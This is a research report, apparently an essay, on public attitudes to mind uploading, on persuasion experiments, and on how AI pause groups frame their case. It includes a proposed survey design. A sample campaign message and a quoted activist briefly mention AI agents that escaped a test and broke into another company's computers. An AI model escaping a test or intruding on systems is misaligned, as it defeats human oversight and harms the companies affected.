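After the stories, a minority (38%) said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey that Thornton ran mainly in the United Kingdom, just over a quarter of 82 people said they would, and almost twice as many refused. Thornton and colleagues take the increase as a sign that people are becoming more open to uploading. But both groups were small, so the increase could be chance. It could also be an effect of the stories, since only the later group had just spent an hour absorbed in them.

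### How similar aims compare

Uploading combines several things that people might like or dislike separately, such as a longer life, a machine in place of a brain, and the death of the body. Polls on other aims help to separate people's views of each. Starting in early 2025, a life-extension enthusiast paid an online polling service to ask Americans unusual questions, and weighted the answers to match the population. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports a more rigorous survey, from about 2021, on computer chips in the brain.

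| Aim | In favour | Opposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living for ever in perfect health and youth (for oneself) | 66% | 14% | Informal polls |
| Freedom to work only as one likes, with robots doing the rest | 51% | 25% | Informal polls |
| Cognitive enhancement for everyone | 42% | 19% | Informal polls |
| Terraforming other planets | 37% | 16% | Informal polls |
| Cryonic preservation, with later revival | 27% | 46% | Informal polls |
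| Safe, cheap and painless change of physical appearance | 23% | 37% | Informal polls |
| Brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% | Pew Research Center |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% | Informal polls |

The informal polls can distinguish a popular aim from an unpopular one, but small differences in their results mean little. Each question went to between 200 and 500 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points. The respondents answer surveys for small rewards, and weighting can't make them typical in every way. The polling service does not allow customers to publish its name beside their results, so outsiders can't check how it finds respondents.

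Wording also had large effects. Support for a life free from compulsory work was 51% when robots did the unwanted jobs, but 38% when goods simply appeared by magic. Only 39% thought it would be good if everyone's real income were ten times higher. Some people probably suspected a catch, just as focus groups did not believe promises that AI would lengthen life. People could likewise dislike uploading partly because they suspect the offer is too good to be true.

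The question about living for ever had one clear advantage because it was about what people would choose for themselves, while most of the others were about what would be good for the world. When Pew asked both kinds of question about brain chips, 20% wanted one for themselves and 13% thought their widespread use would be good for society. If the difference is as small for other aims, it explains only a little of living for ever's lead over cryonics.

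The informal polls did not include uploading, but terraforming is a rough comparison. Brewer and Cuddy's respondents liked terraforming distinctly more than uploading, so uploading would probably fall below terraforming in the table too, perhaps near cryonics, and well above superintelligence.

### Longer life, with a way out

In the popular version of immortality, respondents would have perfect health and youth and could change their minds at any time if they got bored. The poll's organiser had wanted to say outright that they could die whenever they liked, but the polling service objected. A separate version that ruled out overpopulation and inequality got almost the same result, so those common objections may matter less than people say.

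Participants in Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Our futures in mind uploading* (2024), were warier of living for ever, perhaps because nobody had promised them that they could choose to die. 41% preferred a fixed extension whose length they would decide, just over a third preferred immortality, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Several feared boredom, loneliness or being unable to die. One who wanted neither wrote, "There is a charm in becoming compost." Thornton concludes that people would welcome longer lives but would be less keen on endless ones.

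Cryonics has the same goal as the popular question but gets less than half as much support. Respondents were told to assume that doctors could revive them a few decades after death and that they would then live for ever, yet only 27% wanted to be preserved. The obvious difference is that cryonics would require them to die first and leave their bodies with strangers. In most of these studies, uploading also begins with the death of the body, and the person must then trust whoever runs the computer.

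People can also want a longer life without wanting society to work for it. In the informal polls, 35% of the Americans asked thought that technology to extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and another 35% thought it should not. So, at a minimum, nearly half of those who would choose to live for ever did not support making it a top priority.

That last comparison assumes the two polls reached similar people, since they had different respondents.

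### Healing people and improving them

In Pew's polling, Americans' support for brain chips depended heavily on their purpose. Chips that help paralysed people to move were favoured by 77%, and chips to treat mental decline in old age by 64%. Only 32% favoured chips that turn thoughts into text, and 25% favoured chips for searching the internet by thought. The surgery might be much the same in each case, so discomfort with having a machine in the brain cannot be the only reason for the lower support.

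Most of them (63%) said that using such a chip to think better would be meddling with nature and would cross a line, while 35% saw it as one more way people try to better themselves. Religion mattered, as it did in the story about the scientist. Among highly religious people, 81% called it meddling with nature, compared with half of those who were not very religious. Women were also more doubtful than men, and only 6% of women thought such chips would be good for society.

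Cognitive enhancement was much more acceptable in the informal polls, with 42% in favour and 19% opposed. The phrase "for everyone" may explain part of that, because unfairness is a common worry. In Pew's survey, 57% expected chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one. The question about enhancement in general also didn't mention an operation, and people may be more willing to support enhancement when they aren't told how it would be done.

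Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced humans could make superintelligence safe, and they are counting on enhancement to improve people's decisions. Most Americans seem to expect brain chips to speed up thinking without improving decisions. Majorities told Pew that the chips would probably make people more productive (62%) and lead to new inventions and solutions (59%), but only 24% thought they would improve people's judgement, and 31% thought they would make it worse.

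### Bodies, copies and control

People accept a frightening technology more readily when they can undo it. Pew found that 59% would find brain chips more acceptable if users could switch the effects off, and 53% if no surgery were needed. Uploading by a scan that destroys the brain meets neither condition. A scan that left the person alive would avoid some of these objections but make another more obvious, because the original would still grow old and die while the copy lived on.

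Many people would mind being that copy themselves. Among Thornton's participants, 28% would accept surviving as a copy, and most were troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human. Many wanted a physical body afterwards, but a robot body did not appeal to most of them, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. In the 2018 research, the kind of body the scientist moved into had made no clear difference. Readers may have been content for him to live in a computer even though they would not choose that for themselves.

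Most of Thornton's participants thought an uploaded life would be worth living, often as a new chapter. They wanted fairly ordinary things from it: friends and family, real feelings and something useful to do.

Control is a harder problem than comfort because it depends on other people. About half of Americans told Pew that hackers would often access people's information if brain chips were common, and 83% wanted stricter testing than for existing medical devices. An upload would be far more exposed than someone with a chip. The clips had helped the people who put torture at the top of Thornton's list understand this.

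Uploading would probably be most popular as a last resort for dying people who wanted to stay with their families, if they could end it when they chose and trusted whoever ran the computer. It would probably be least popular as a way to make minds that outthink everyone else. The upload rationale depends on uploads that can compete with superintelligence or help make it safe, which is much closer to the least popular use.

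## How would people react to a pause meant to give time for uploading?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that presents an AI pause as time for mind uploading, so any answer must be inferred from polls on the separate ideas and from persuasion research on other subjects. Adding uploading to a safety argument would most likely reduce support for a pause by a few percentage points. Giving uploading as the only reason would probably reduce support more, though many people would still back the pause for their own reasons.

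Other outcomes are possible. Listeners might ignore the extra reason, or a hopeful aim might win over people who are unmoved by warnings.

### Can a weak reason spoil a strong one?

Audiences often seem to average the reasons they hear instead of adding them up, so adding a weak reason to a strong one makes the case less persuasive, though campaigners usually expect an extra reason to help. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found that people designing a $1,750 scholarship expected it to look more generous with another $15 for books, but the people judging it thought the larger package was less generous.

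The dilution effect is slightly different, because the extra information is irrelevant to the judgement. For example, people might expect less of a hard-working student after learning the student's favourite colour. Mentioning uploading could cause either problem, because some listeners would see it as a minor benefit of a pause and others would not see what it has to do with AI safety.

The same averaging can happen with arguments. In *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), 34 smokers read either a government list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest reasons from it. Those who read two reasons were more inclined to quit, averaging 5.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.90 for those who read ten. Among 107 students, three reasons to vote also worked better than ten, with intention to vote averaging 6.25 against 5.54. Both samples were small, and cutting a list from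 ten reasons to two or three is a much bigger change than leaving out one.

The effect of adding reasons seems to depend heavily on how weak they are. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch gave 123 young adults a strong argument for an annual health check, that it can catch heart disease early. With that argument alone, the average attitude toward the check was 3.56 out of 5. Adding three moderately good arguments, such as savings for the health system, raised the average to 4.07. Adding three very weak ones instead, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered it to 3.11. Adding clearly weak arguments also reduced support for a railway project (from 3.75 to 3.47) and for renovating a swimming pool (from 4.32 to 4.04).

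So the effect of mentioning uploading would depend on whether listeners consider it a fair reason or a silly one. The effect might also be smaller than in these experiments, where readers saw three or four weak arguments before the strong one. A campaigner would more likely make the safety argument first and then add only uploading. Obermaier and Koch also chose subjects that their readers had little stake in, and they suggest that people who care about an issue may find the same weak arguments stronger.

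*When Less is More* is closer in subject because its three studies tested dilution partly with arguments about AI regulation. The first study suggested that adding a weak argument reduces persuasion, but the second failed to replicate this. In the third, adding a weak argument reduced persuasion when the case went against people's initial position. If the same is true of a pause, the uploading argument would do the most harm among people who initially oppose one, the people campaigners need to win over.

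Adding a weak reason for a pause might even make AI seem less dangerous. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes experiments on drug advertisements in which people read about either two major side effects or the same two plus two minor ones. Those who read the longer list thought the side effects were less severe overall and found the drug more appealing. The parallel is loose because uploading isn't a minor danger, but a speaker who goes straight from human extinction to living in a computer may make extinction sound like part of the same fantasy.

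### A strange aim and a suspect speaker

For many people, uploading would count against the pause, whereas averaging assumes that even a weak reason counts slightly in favour. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the main results. In the survey, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers, and 71% supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. Someone who wants that ban has a reason to dislike a pause meant to produce enhanced digital people.

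Wording probably explains part of this hostility, since cognitive enhancement "for everyone" had more supporters than opponents in the informal polls. A campaigner who talked about making people healthier and wiser would meet less resistance than one who talked about machines and upgrades, though that advantage might not last once people asked how this would be done.

Mentioning uploading could also make voters wonder whether the campaigner cares about safety at all. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a forum post, argues that such suspicion can be reasonable. A bad argument is evidence that the speaker judges arguments poorly, so the speaker's best argument may have faults that the listener can't see. It also suggests that the speaker is willing to use faulty arguments to convince people.

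The best evidence on suspicion comes from fundraising. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012), in *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, worked with a university that emailed former students who had never donated. Some emails gave a selfish reason (giving makes people feel good), some gave an unselfish one (it helps students and staff), and some gave both. Of the 994 people who opened the emails, 6.5% donated after reading one kind of reason and 3.0% after reading both. Only 46 people donated, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

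In a second experiment, with 159 undergraduates, giving two reasons of the same kind did not reduce willingness to give. Willingness averaged 4.51 out of 7 when the reasons were all selfish or all unselfish, and 3.80 when the message mixed them. A third experiment, with 88 undergraduates, suggested that readers resisted mixed reasons because the mix made them more aware that someone was trying to persuade them.

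A campaign that offers both public safety and a personal escape from death would mix reasons in much the same way. But a request for money probably puts people more on guard than a poll question about a law. The selfish reason in the emails was also about benefit to the reader, but with uploading, listeners might suspect that the speaker was the one who would benefit, which could make them warier than the former students were.

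### Reasons people may ignore

Verasight found that most Americans already favour a pause when a pollster gives them hardly any reason to. They presumably have their own reasons, so another from a campaigner might make little difference. A truck driver who fears for his job, for example, could be indifferent to a speech about uploading and still want AI to stop.

Extra arguments can also both help and hurt a case. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes three experiments on product endorsements and restaurant reviews. In one, 369 people read an Instagram post with either three or nine arguments for a brand of coffee. Readers of nine arguments thought the writer knew more about the coffee but was more biased, and they were no keener to try it. In another, 374 people read either one favourable review of a restaurant or ten by the same reviewer, and again the two impressions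 cancelled out.

People who are paying little attention may even be impressed by the number of arguments. Catapano describes an older experiment in which students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Students with little stake in the policy found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Many voters probably also have little stake in AI policy, which few rank among their main concerns.

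None of these experiments used an argument as odd as uploading, though. Readers can skim past another reason to buy coffee, but a plan to copy people's minds into computers would probably make even inattentive voters stop and think, so support would be less likely to stay exactly where it was.

### Could a hopeful aim win people over?

Some people may oppose a pause because it sounds like giving up on progress, and a safety warning gives them nothing to look forward to. They might accept a pause that led to something they wanted, and uploading could appeal to them as a way to live longer. The health-check experiment suggests that uploading would add to the safety argument if they thought it a moderately good reason for a pause.

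Uploading might also energise some people who already support a pause. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) reports research by Omair Akhtar and colleagues in which weak arguments for a cause led people who already believed in it to do more for it than strong arguments did. A pause campaign could therefore gain volunteers from a message that lost it votes, and a poll of overall support would not show the gain.

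However, hopeful messages about technology can weaken support for restraint. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) had some participants read that AI is good for the environment. Those participants became more optimistic about AI's environmental effects and less supportive of regulation. A message about uploading might not have this effect, because it would praise a different technology and present AI as a dangerous alternative. But a listener excited about uploading could easily conclude that more AI would bring it sooner.

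Engagious's focus groups also disbelieved grand promises about health and longevity, and uploading is an even grander promise. An overall rise in support therefore seems the least likely outcome, although support could rise among people who already like the idea of uploading.

### What existing polls leave open

Separate polls can't show how many people would accept both a pause and its aim. If 67% of people support a pause and 42% favour cognitive enhancement, as in the polls by Verasight and the life-extension enthusiast, the overlap must be between 9% of the population (67 + 42 − 100) and 42%, the size of the smaller group. It would be about 28% if the two opinions were independent, but there is no reason to assume they are.

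Pauketat and colleagues asked the same people about both a pause and uploading, which gives better evidence of how the two views overlap. In their survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 59% opposed uploading. These figures imply that between 28% and 59% of respondents held both views. The minimum is approximate because the uploading figure seems to leave out people with no opinion. If a tenth of respondents had no opinion on uploading, the minimum would drop to about 22%.

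At least about a fifth of Americans probably both wanted a pause and disliked uploading in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues published their data, so an easy first step would be to count the overlap exactly.

If these people heard an upload message, some would still want the pause whatever came next, and others would turn against it. The survey doesn't show how many would do each, and even an exact count of these people wouldn't.

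If one in five of those who wanted a pause and opposed uploading stopped supporting the pause when they heard it was meant to give time for uploading, support would fall by between 6 and 12 points, because that group makes up between 28% and 59% of respondents. But up to 31% of respondents could be people who liked uploading and did not support a pause, and some of them might start supporting it. The survey therefore doesn't show whether total support would rise or fall.

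### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle the question by describing the same pause to everyone and varying only the reason. They would assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | Reason given for the pause |
|---|---|
| No reason | None, only a description of the law |
| Safety alone | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence |
| Safety, then uploading | The same danger, with uploading as the next step |
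| Uploading alone | People should become digital before machines outgrow them |
| Safety, then cures | The same danger, with medical research as the next step |

The uploading message differs from a plain safety message by giving a second reason for a pause, and a strange one. The group that reads about cures also gets a second reason, but one that hardly anyone finds strange. Without that group, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in support came from adding a second reason or from the strangeness of uploading.

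Setting a fixed term for the pause keeps the policy the same for every group, whereas groups that read about different conditions for ending it would be judging different laws. Ten years is long enough for either aim to sound relevant, though uploading would probably take longer.

A survey testing these messages should show each person only one. Weaver and Garcia report in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* that people average the value of a package's parts when they judge it by itself, but add them up when they compare two packages side by side. Showing everyone both messages and asking which is better could therefore make mentioning uploading look helpful when it would hurt in an ordinary speech or leaflet.

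The main question would be whether people support or oppose the law. Researchers would then have people choose between the law and mandatory safety standards, since most voters preferred standards when given that choice. They should wait for both answers before asking whether the writer seemed biased or had a hidden agenda, how strange the plan sounded, and how dangerous AI seemed, because asking earlier could make people suspicious of the writer.

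The number of people needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that support the pause. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

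If support is 67% with the safety message, detecting a fall to 62% takes about 1,430 people per group, or 7,150 for all five groups. Detecting a fall to 57% takes about 370 per group. A ten-year pause might start with less support than the pause in Verasight's question, but the sample size needed would change little. Detecting a 5-point fall from 50% would take about 1,560 people per group.

The larger study would be worth the money. We should expect a sentence or two to shift responses by about five points, and a study with 370 people per group would usually miss an effect that small. Testing three main comparisons while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would take about 1,910 people per group.

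### Two sample messages

Everyone would first read the same description: "A proposed law would stop companies from building AI more capable than today's for ten years. People could still use the AI products that exist now." The group that got no reason would stop there, and the others would read one message. The safety message could be:

> Nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to control stronger AI before anyone builds it. During the pause, companies could keep selling today's AI. The law would apply only to new, more capable systems.

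The version with uploading would keep the first three sentences and change the last two:

> Nobody yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to control stronger AI before anyone builds it. During the pause, scientists would also try to copy people's minds onto computers. The copies could live for centuries and help keep later AI safe.

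The two messages are the same length, so length could not explain a difference in support. The last two sentences of the safety message mostly repeat the description of the law and should do little to persuade anyone. In their place, the group that reads about cures would read that scientists would use today's AI to look for treatments, and that people could live longer without waiting for stronger AI.

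A message that gives only the upload rationale is harder to write, because that rationale is itself a kind of warning that machines could leave people behind. The message could say that a pause would let people become digital before anyone builds a much smarter AI, and leave out loss of control and the break-in. Some readers would still sense a threat, so the result would probably slightly overstate the appeal of the upload rationale.

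The description of uploading also has to be fair. Pauketat and colleagues gave respondents arguments for uploading, such as longer lives free from disease, and against it, such as the worry that uploaded people would no longer be truly human. A campaign message wouldn't include the objections, but it shouldn't hide what uploading is. "Copy people's minds onto computers" is blunt enough for most readers to understand. Before the main study, researchers could check this by asking a small group to explain the plan in their own words.

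### What each result would mean

The most useful comparison is between the group that read only about safety and the group that read about safety and then uploading. If support were lower in the second group, and similarly lower in the group that read about cures, that would suggest that almost any extra aim weakens the safety argument. If support were lower only with uploading, the likely cause would be uploading itself, either because people found it strange or because it made them distrust the writer.

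Separating those two causes would be harder. If readers of the upload message rated the writer as more biased, that would fit the suspicion explanation, but people who dislike uploading might call its supporters biased for that reason alone. Researchers could test suspicion directly by attributing the same message to different sources. If the fall disappeared when the message came from, say, a group of doctors instead of an uploading company, suspicion would be the better explanation.

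If support for a pause were the same whether people heard the safety reason alone or followed by the uploading reason, that would be evidence that they ignore the extra reason. With 1,430 people per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 3.4 points, so finding no difference would make a fall of 5 points unlikely. A small study that found no significant difference would be much weaker evidence.

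If uploading and cures each raised support for a pause, people would seem to want a hopeful aim of almost any kind. If only cures raised support, that would suggest campaigners should offer a hopeful aim that is more familiar than uploading.

A survey should compare support for a pause justified only by uploading with support for a pause presented without a reason, because many people would bring their own reasons to either version. If support were about the same, the upload rationale would have added nothing, even if 60% of the people who read it backed the pause. If the rationale lowered support, it would have driven away people who already wanted a pause. If it raised support, that would be the first good evidence that this rationale can persuade the public by itself.

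An average could also hide opposite reactions in different groups. Young men who follow science news might become more supportive of the pause while religious voters turned against it. To check for this, researchers could ask participants about uploading a week or two before the experiment, mixed in with questions on other technologies. Splitting the sample by their answers would leave fewer people in each comparison, so researchers could detect only fairly large differences.

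In a real campaign, opponents would also describe the plan. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) argues that the size of a framing effect depends on the audience, the message and the competition between messages. A follow-up study could therefore show every group a reply from an opponent of the pause and ask for their views again. For readers of the upload message, the reply would attack the plan to copy minds, which most of them would have first heard of only minutes earlier.

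## Why do pause groups argue from risk?

Pause groups argue from risk mainly because risk is why their leaders want a pause. No leader is on record as saying they leave out mind uploading because it polls badly. Some leaders have given practical reasons for a narrow message. They say a movement needs one clear demand and room for supporters who disagree about nearly everything else. Outsiders have suggested less flattering motives, but with little evidence.

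### What the groups ask for

In 2026, PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, described its ultimate goal as preventing catastrophe, an aim in which uploading plays no part. It wants a binding treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI, because it thinks humanity should not build superintelligence until people know how to keep it safe and under control. It regards the pause as a means to that goal and would back a better policy if one appeared.

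PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, the founder of PauseAI US says the aim is a treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and development can continue safely. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians and drafts policy, also warns of extinction.

MIRI makes the starkest public case, writing in May 2026 that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI describes its work since 2024 as telling policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that cites geopolitical instability and misuse, as well as extinction, as grounds for a halt.

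The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In its preamble, governments declare their alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. Neither the preamble nor the first four articles mention uploading or human enhancement.

The definitions in this draft could even get in the way of uploading. It defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which describes an upload fairly well. It defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An ordinary upload would not meet that second definition, but the greatly enhanced uploads that might solve alignment could. The draft makes no exception for uploads, which it probably would if it were meant to make time for uploading.

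MIRI does discuss enhancement elsewhere on the book's website. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, it doubts that brain-computer interfaces could keep people competitive, and compares the idea to building cyborg horses a few years before the first mass-market car. But the reason it gives for a halt is that AI could kill everyone.

The Future of Life Institute argues from a wider set of dangers. Alongside the text of its *Statement on Superintelligence*, it lists economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible extinction. Keep the Future Human, a website for an essay by the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, emphasizes the danger of machines replacing people.

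The Future of Life Institute has also come close to rejecting uploading outright. In the preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it complains of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The preamble doesn't mention uploading, but most readers would count moving people into computers as altering humanity. The more than 900 people and 313 organisations that have signed the declaration don't necessarily share this complaint, because only the institute put its name to the preamble, and the signatories agreed with "the spirit of" the principles that follow.

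According to Blaze Media (2025), Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the world had rejected human cloning for fear of losing control over the species, and that it could stop superintelligence in the same way. A campaigner who used this argument would have trouble also asking for time to develop mind uploading, which is another way of copying people.

### One clear demand

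In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, urged supporters to spend several days contacting journalists and politicians. Fournes suggested a short request for each country. Supporters in the United States would call for Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, for the sake of national security and perhaps a Nobel Peace Prize, and those in Britain would call for their government to convene a summit on a treaty. Fournes was willing to appeal to politicians' ambitions, but survival was still the reason for acting.

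Replying to critics on LessWrong, Fournes explained why PauseAI organises around a pause even though it would welcome many other safety policies. Fournes argued that a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand" to hold it together, and that a precise demand makes it harder for hostile politicians to capture the movement for other purposes. Fournes leaves it mostly to policy groups to tailor the case to policymakers.

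This argument is about the demand for a pause, which a group could make for reasons of both safety and mind uploading. Uploading would complicate the demand only if the treaty had to last until uploads existed, because supporters would then have to defend a view about brain science as well as one about AI.

Another PauseAI rule does restrict the reasons supporters give. It asks them to describe both the problem and the solution consistently, because PauseAI thinks politicians judge a movement by its numbers, commitment and unity. Local chapters can add to a small set of founding documents but not contradict them, and the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. PauseAI would presumably consider a chapter that began campaigning for uploading to have departed from the shared message.

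PauseAI has also published a list of ways its movement could fail. People might think a pause would hand victory to China, or see PauseAI's members as Luddites. The movement might drift, fall under someone else's control, attract violent people, or absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. The list does not include association with transhumanism.

A pause group that fears being seen as Luddite might even benefit from a hopeful technological aim, though medical research would probably serve it better than uploading.

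Fournes discusses PauseAI's reputation openly, and has written that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from the group to protect a middle position. If PauseAI's leaders worried about how uploading sounds to voters, they might well have mentioned it by now. More likely, they don't think about uploading enough to need a policy on it.

Yudkowsky gives a different reason for keeping the case simple. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, that what the public already accepts is enough to motivate policy, which gives campaigners a reason not to add any contentious claims. His argument has some support, since 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. But most of the same voters preferred safety standards to a ban, so what they accept may be enough to motivate a law but not a pause.

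### Room for different reasons

Elmore has described PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier AI "for whatever reason they may have". Its members include people who fear extinction, artists who fear for their copyrights and jobs, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists, and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore mainly fears extinction and thinks most leaders of both PauseAI organisations do too. Elmore also worries about harm to digital minds, if AI systems turn out to be conscious, and thinks a pause is the only safe course for them too.

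A pause coalition can hold together because its members don't have to agree on why they want a pause. An artist and someone who fears extinction both gain if companies stop building more powerful models. A transhumanist who wants time to develop mind uploading could join too, but neither the transhumanist nor a climate activist would be entitled to have the group's leaflets make their case.

PauseAI wants its supporters to rally around catastrophic risk, while PauseAI US accepts anyone who agrees on the pause, whatever their reasons. Mind uploading would therefore not fit PauseAI's message, but in PauseAI US it would be one more private reason to support a pause.

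The Statement on Superintelligence gives its signatories even more freedom, because its operative text includes no reason for the prohibition. It only calls for the prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it, scientific agreement and public support. The institute listed the dangers in a separate paragraph of context. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, a campaign group.

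The signatories gave conflicting reasons. Hardin quotes Bengio on what scientists must learn "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Hardin also quotes Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, who calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements. Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, wanted clear moral limits so that AI could relieve suffering. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed.

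Soares also supported the Statement. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that he would have written it differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences. The difference with Moore is substantial, since MIRI's 2024 announcement said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, while Moore thinks nobody needs it. Soares and Moore can support the same prohibition because its text leaves open whether it should ever end.

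Arguing for uploading would force pause groups to discuss what comes after a pause. If the Statement had asked for a prohibition until people could be uploaded, anyone signing it would have endorsed uploading. Even mentioning uploading as one possible use of the time would have given some signatories a reason to refuse.

The declaration of March 2026 shows that some allies take care to state their own reasons. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, supported the spirit of the declaration's principles but attached its own statement, which insisted that work is essential to human dignity and must be central to any debate on AI policy. A union federation that felt the need to clarify its position on work would probably also comment on a sentence about digital people.

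The Future of Life Institute is proud of the breadth of its alliance. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". That is a stated reason for keeping to the concerns its allies share, though it doesn't mention uploading.

### Allies who oppose transhumanism

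Some of the people on that shared ground regard transhumanism as the enemy. Joe Allen is the clearest example. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes him as the former "transhumanism editor" of War Room, Bannon's podcast. His book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War against Humanity*, as quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), defines transhumanism as a great merger of humankind with the machine, which fairly describes how critics see uploading.

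Allen left the podcast after five years to help start Humans First, a group that organises people on the left and right against large AI companies. At a town hall attended by Spitfire News, all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising, and Allen sat at the back. An organiser told the reporter that the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, had incubated the group before it became independent.

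Allen's case against AI is partly religious. Gold reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* that in March 2026 Allen told several hundred members of First Baptist Church in Dallas that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI. Yet Allen also argues from safety. Semafor reports that at a debate in September, Allen called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies.

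Allen has worked with the Future of Life Institute as well. Tegmark invited Allen to a small meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans in January 2026, according to The Verge (2026). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that about 90 people attended the New Orleans meeting, including church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and people who had recruited Sanders to run for president. The meeting produced the declaration, and 94% of those present approved even its least popular position.

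Other allies use similar language. In Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". At a conference of national conservatives, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called for a holy war against AI developers and described the industry as largely made up of transhumanists.

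A principle in favour of uploading would almost certainly have received far less than 94% support in New Orleans. The declaration also opposes both granting AI systems legal personhood and designing systems that would deserve it. An upload would deserve personhood if it were the person whose brain was scanned, so the allies would have to decide whether uploads are people in order to campaign for uploading. They don't have to decide this to campaign for a pause alone.

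If a pause group added uploading to its safety message, the effect on allies could matter more to its campaign than the effect on voters. Public support would probably fall by a few percentage points, but a pastor or union leader who left could take a whole audience along. This is a guess about how coalitions behave, because nobody has asked these allies what they would do.

### Transhumanists on the same side

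Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known pause campaigners with transhumanist hopes, and those hopes have not kept them out of the wider movement. One of them, who hopes that humans will one day enhance themselves, gave a talk at Harvard and then saw a meeting there of Humans First, a group that a leading opponent of transhumanism helped to start. Spitfire News reports that he called it "hopeful stuff".

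The alliance may survive because the two sides want the same thing now and disagree about something that may be decades away. Allen's friends might be more worried if MIRI put uploading into a bill. But it is easy to find out that MIRI's leaders are interested in uploading, and some Humans First supporters have read their book. A man on his way to the Manhattan town hall told Spitfire News that the book had made him want to attend.

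Less prominent supporters of a pause also hope for technological progress. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 announcement wanted a moratorium on artificial general intelligence that would still allow rapid progress in extending life and settling nearby space, neither of which requires such AI. This person rejected uploading as a strategy because it seemed many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. They thought it more promising to pause AI, regulate it heavily and attach a moral stigma to it.

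If uploading cannot arrive in time to help, mentioning it adds nothing to the case for acting now. That is a better reason to leave it out than any poll. Most experts doubt the timing, which suggests that many campaigners would agree.

Another participant saw a drawback in offering people so little. Without AI's help, progress on longer lives could take many decades, and it would be hard to persuade people to live "essentially a 20th century life" so that others could benefit after they died. Transhumanists who expect AI to cure ageing may need more than a warning before they accept a pause. However, they are far fewer than churchgoers or trade unionists, so a campaign seeking a majority has little reason to put them first.

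### What outsiders infer

Critics have read hidden motives into the way pause groups present themselves. The sharpest accusation related to uploading appeared in Truthdig, where a critic said that Yudkowsky and Soares left their transhumanist hopes out of their book. They did leave them out, and both had expressed those hopes elsewhere, but the critic infers the motive. They may have left them out because they were beside the point, since a book about why superintelligence would kill everyone does not need a chapter on uploading.

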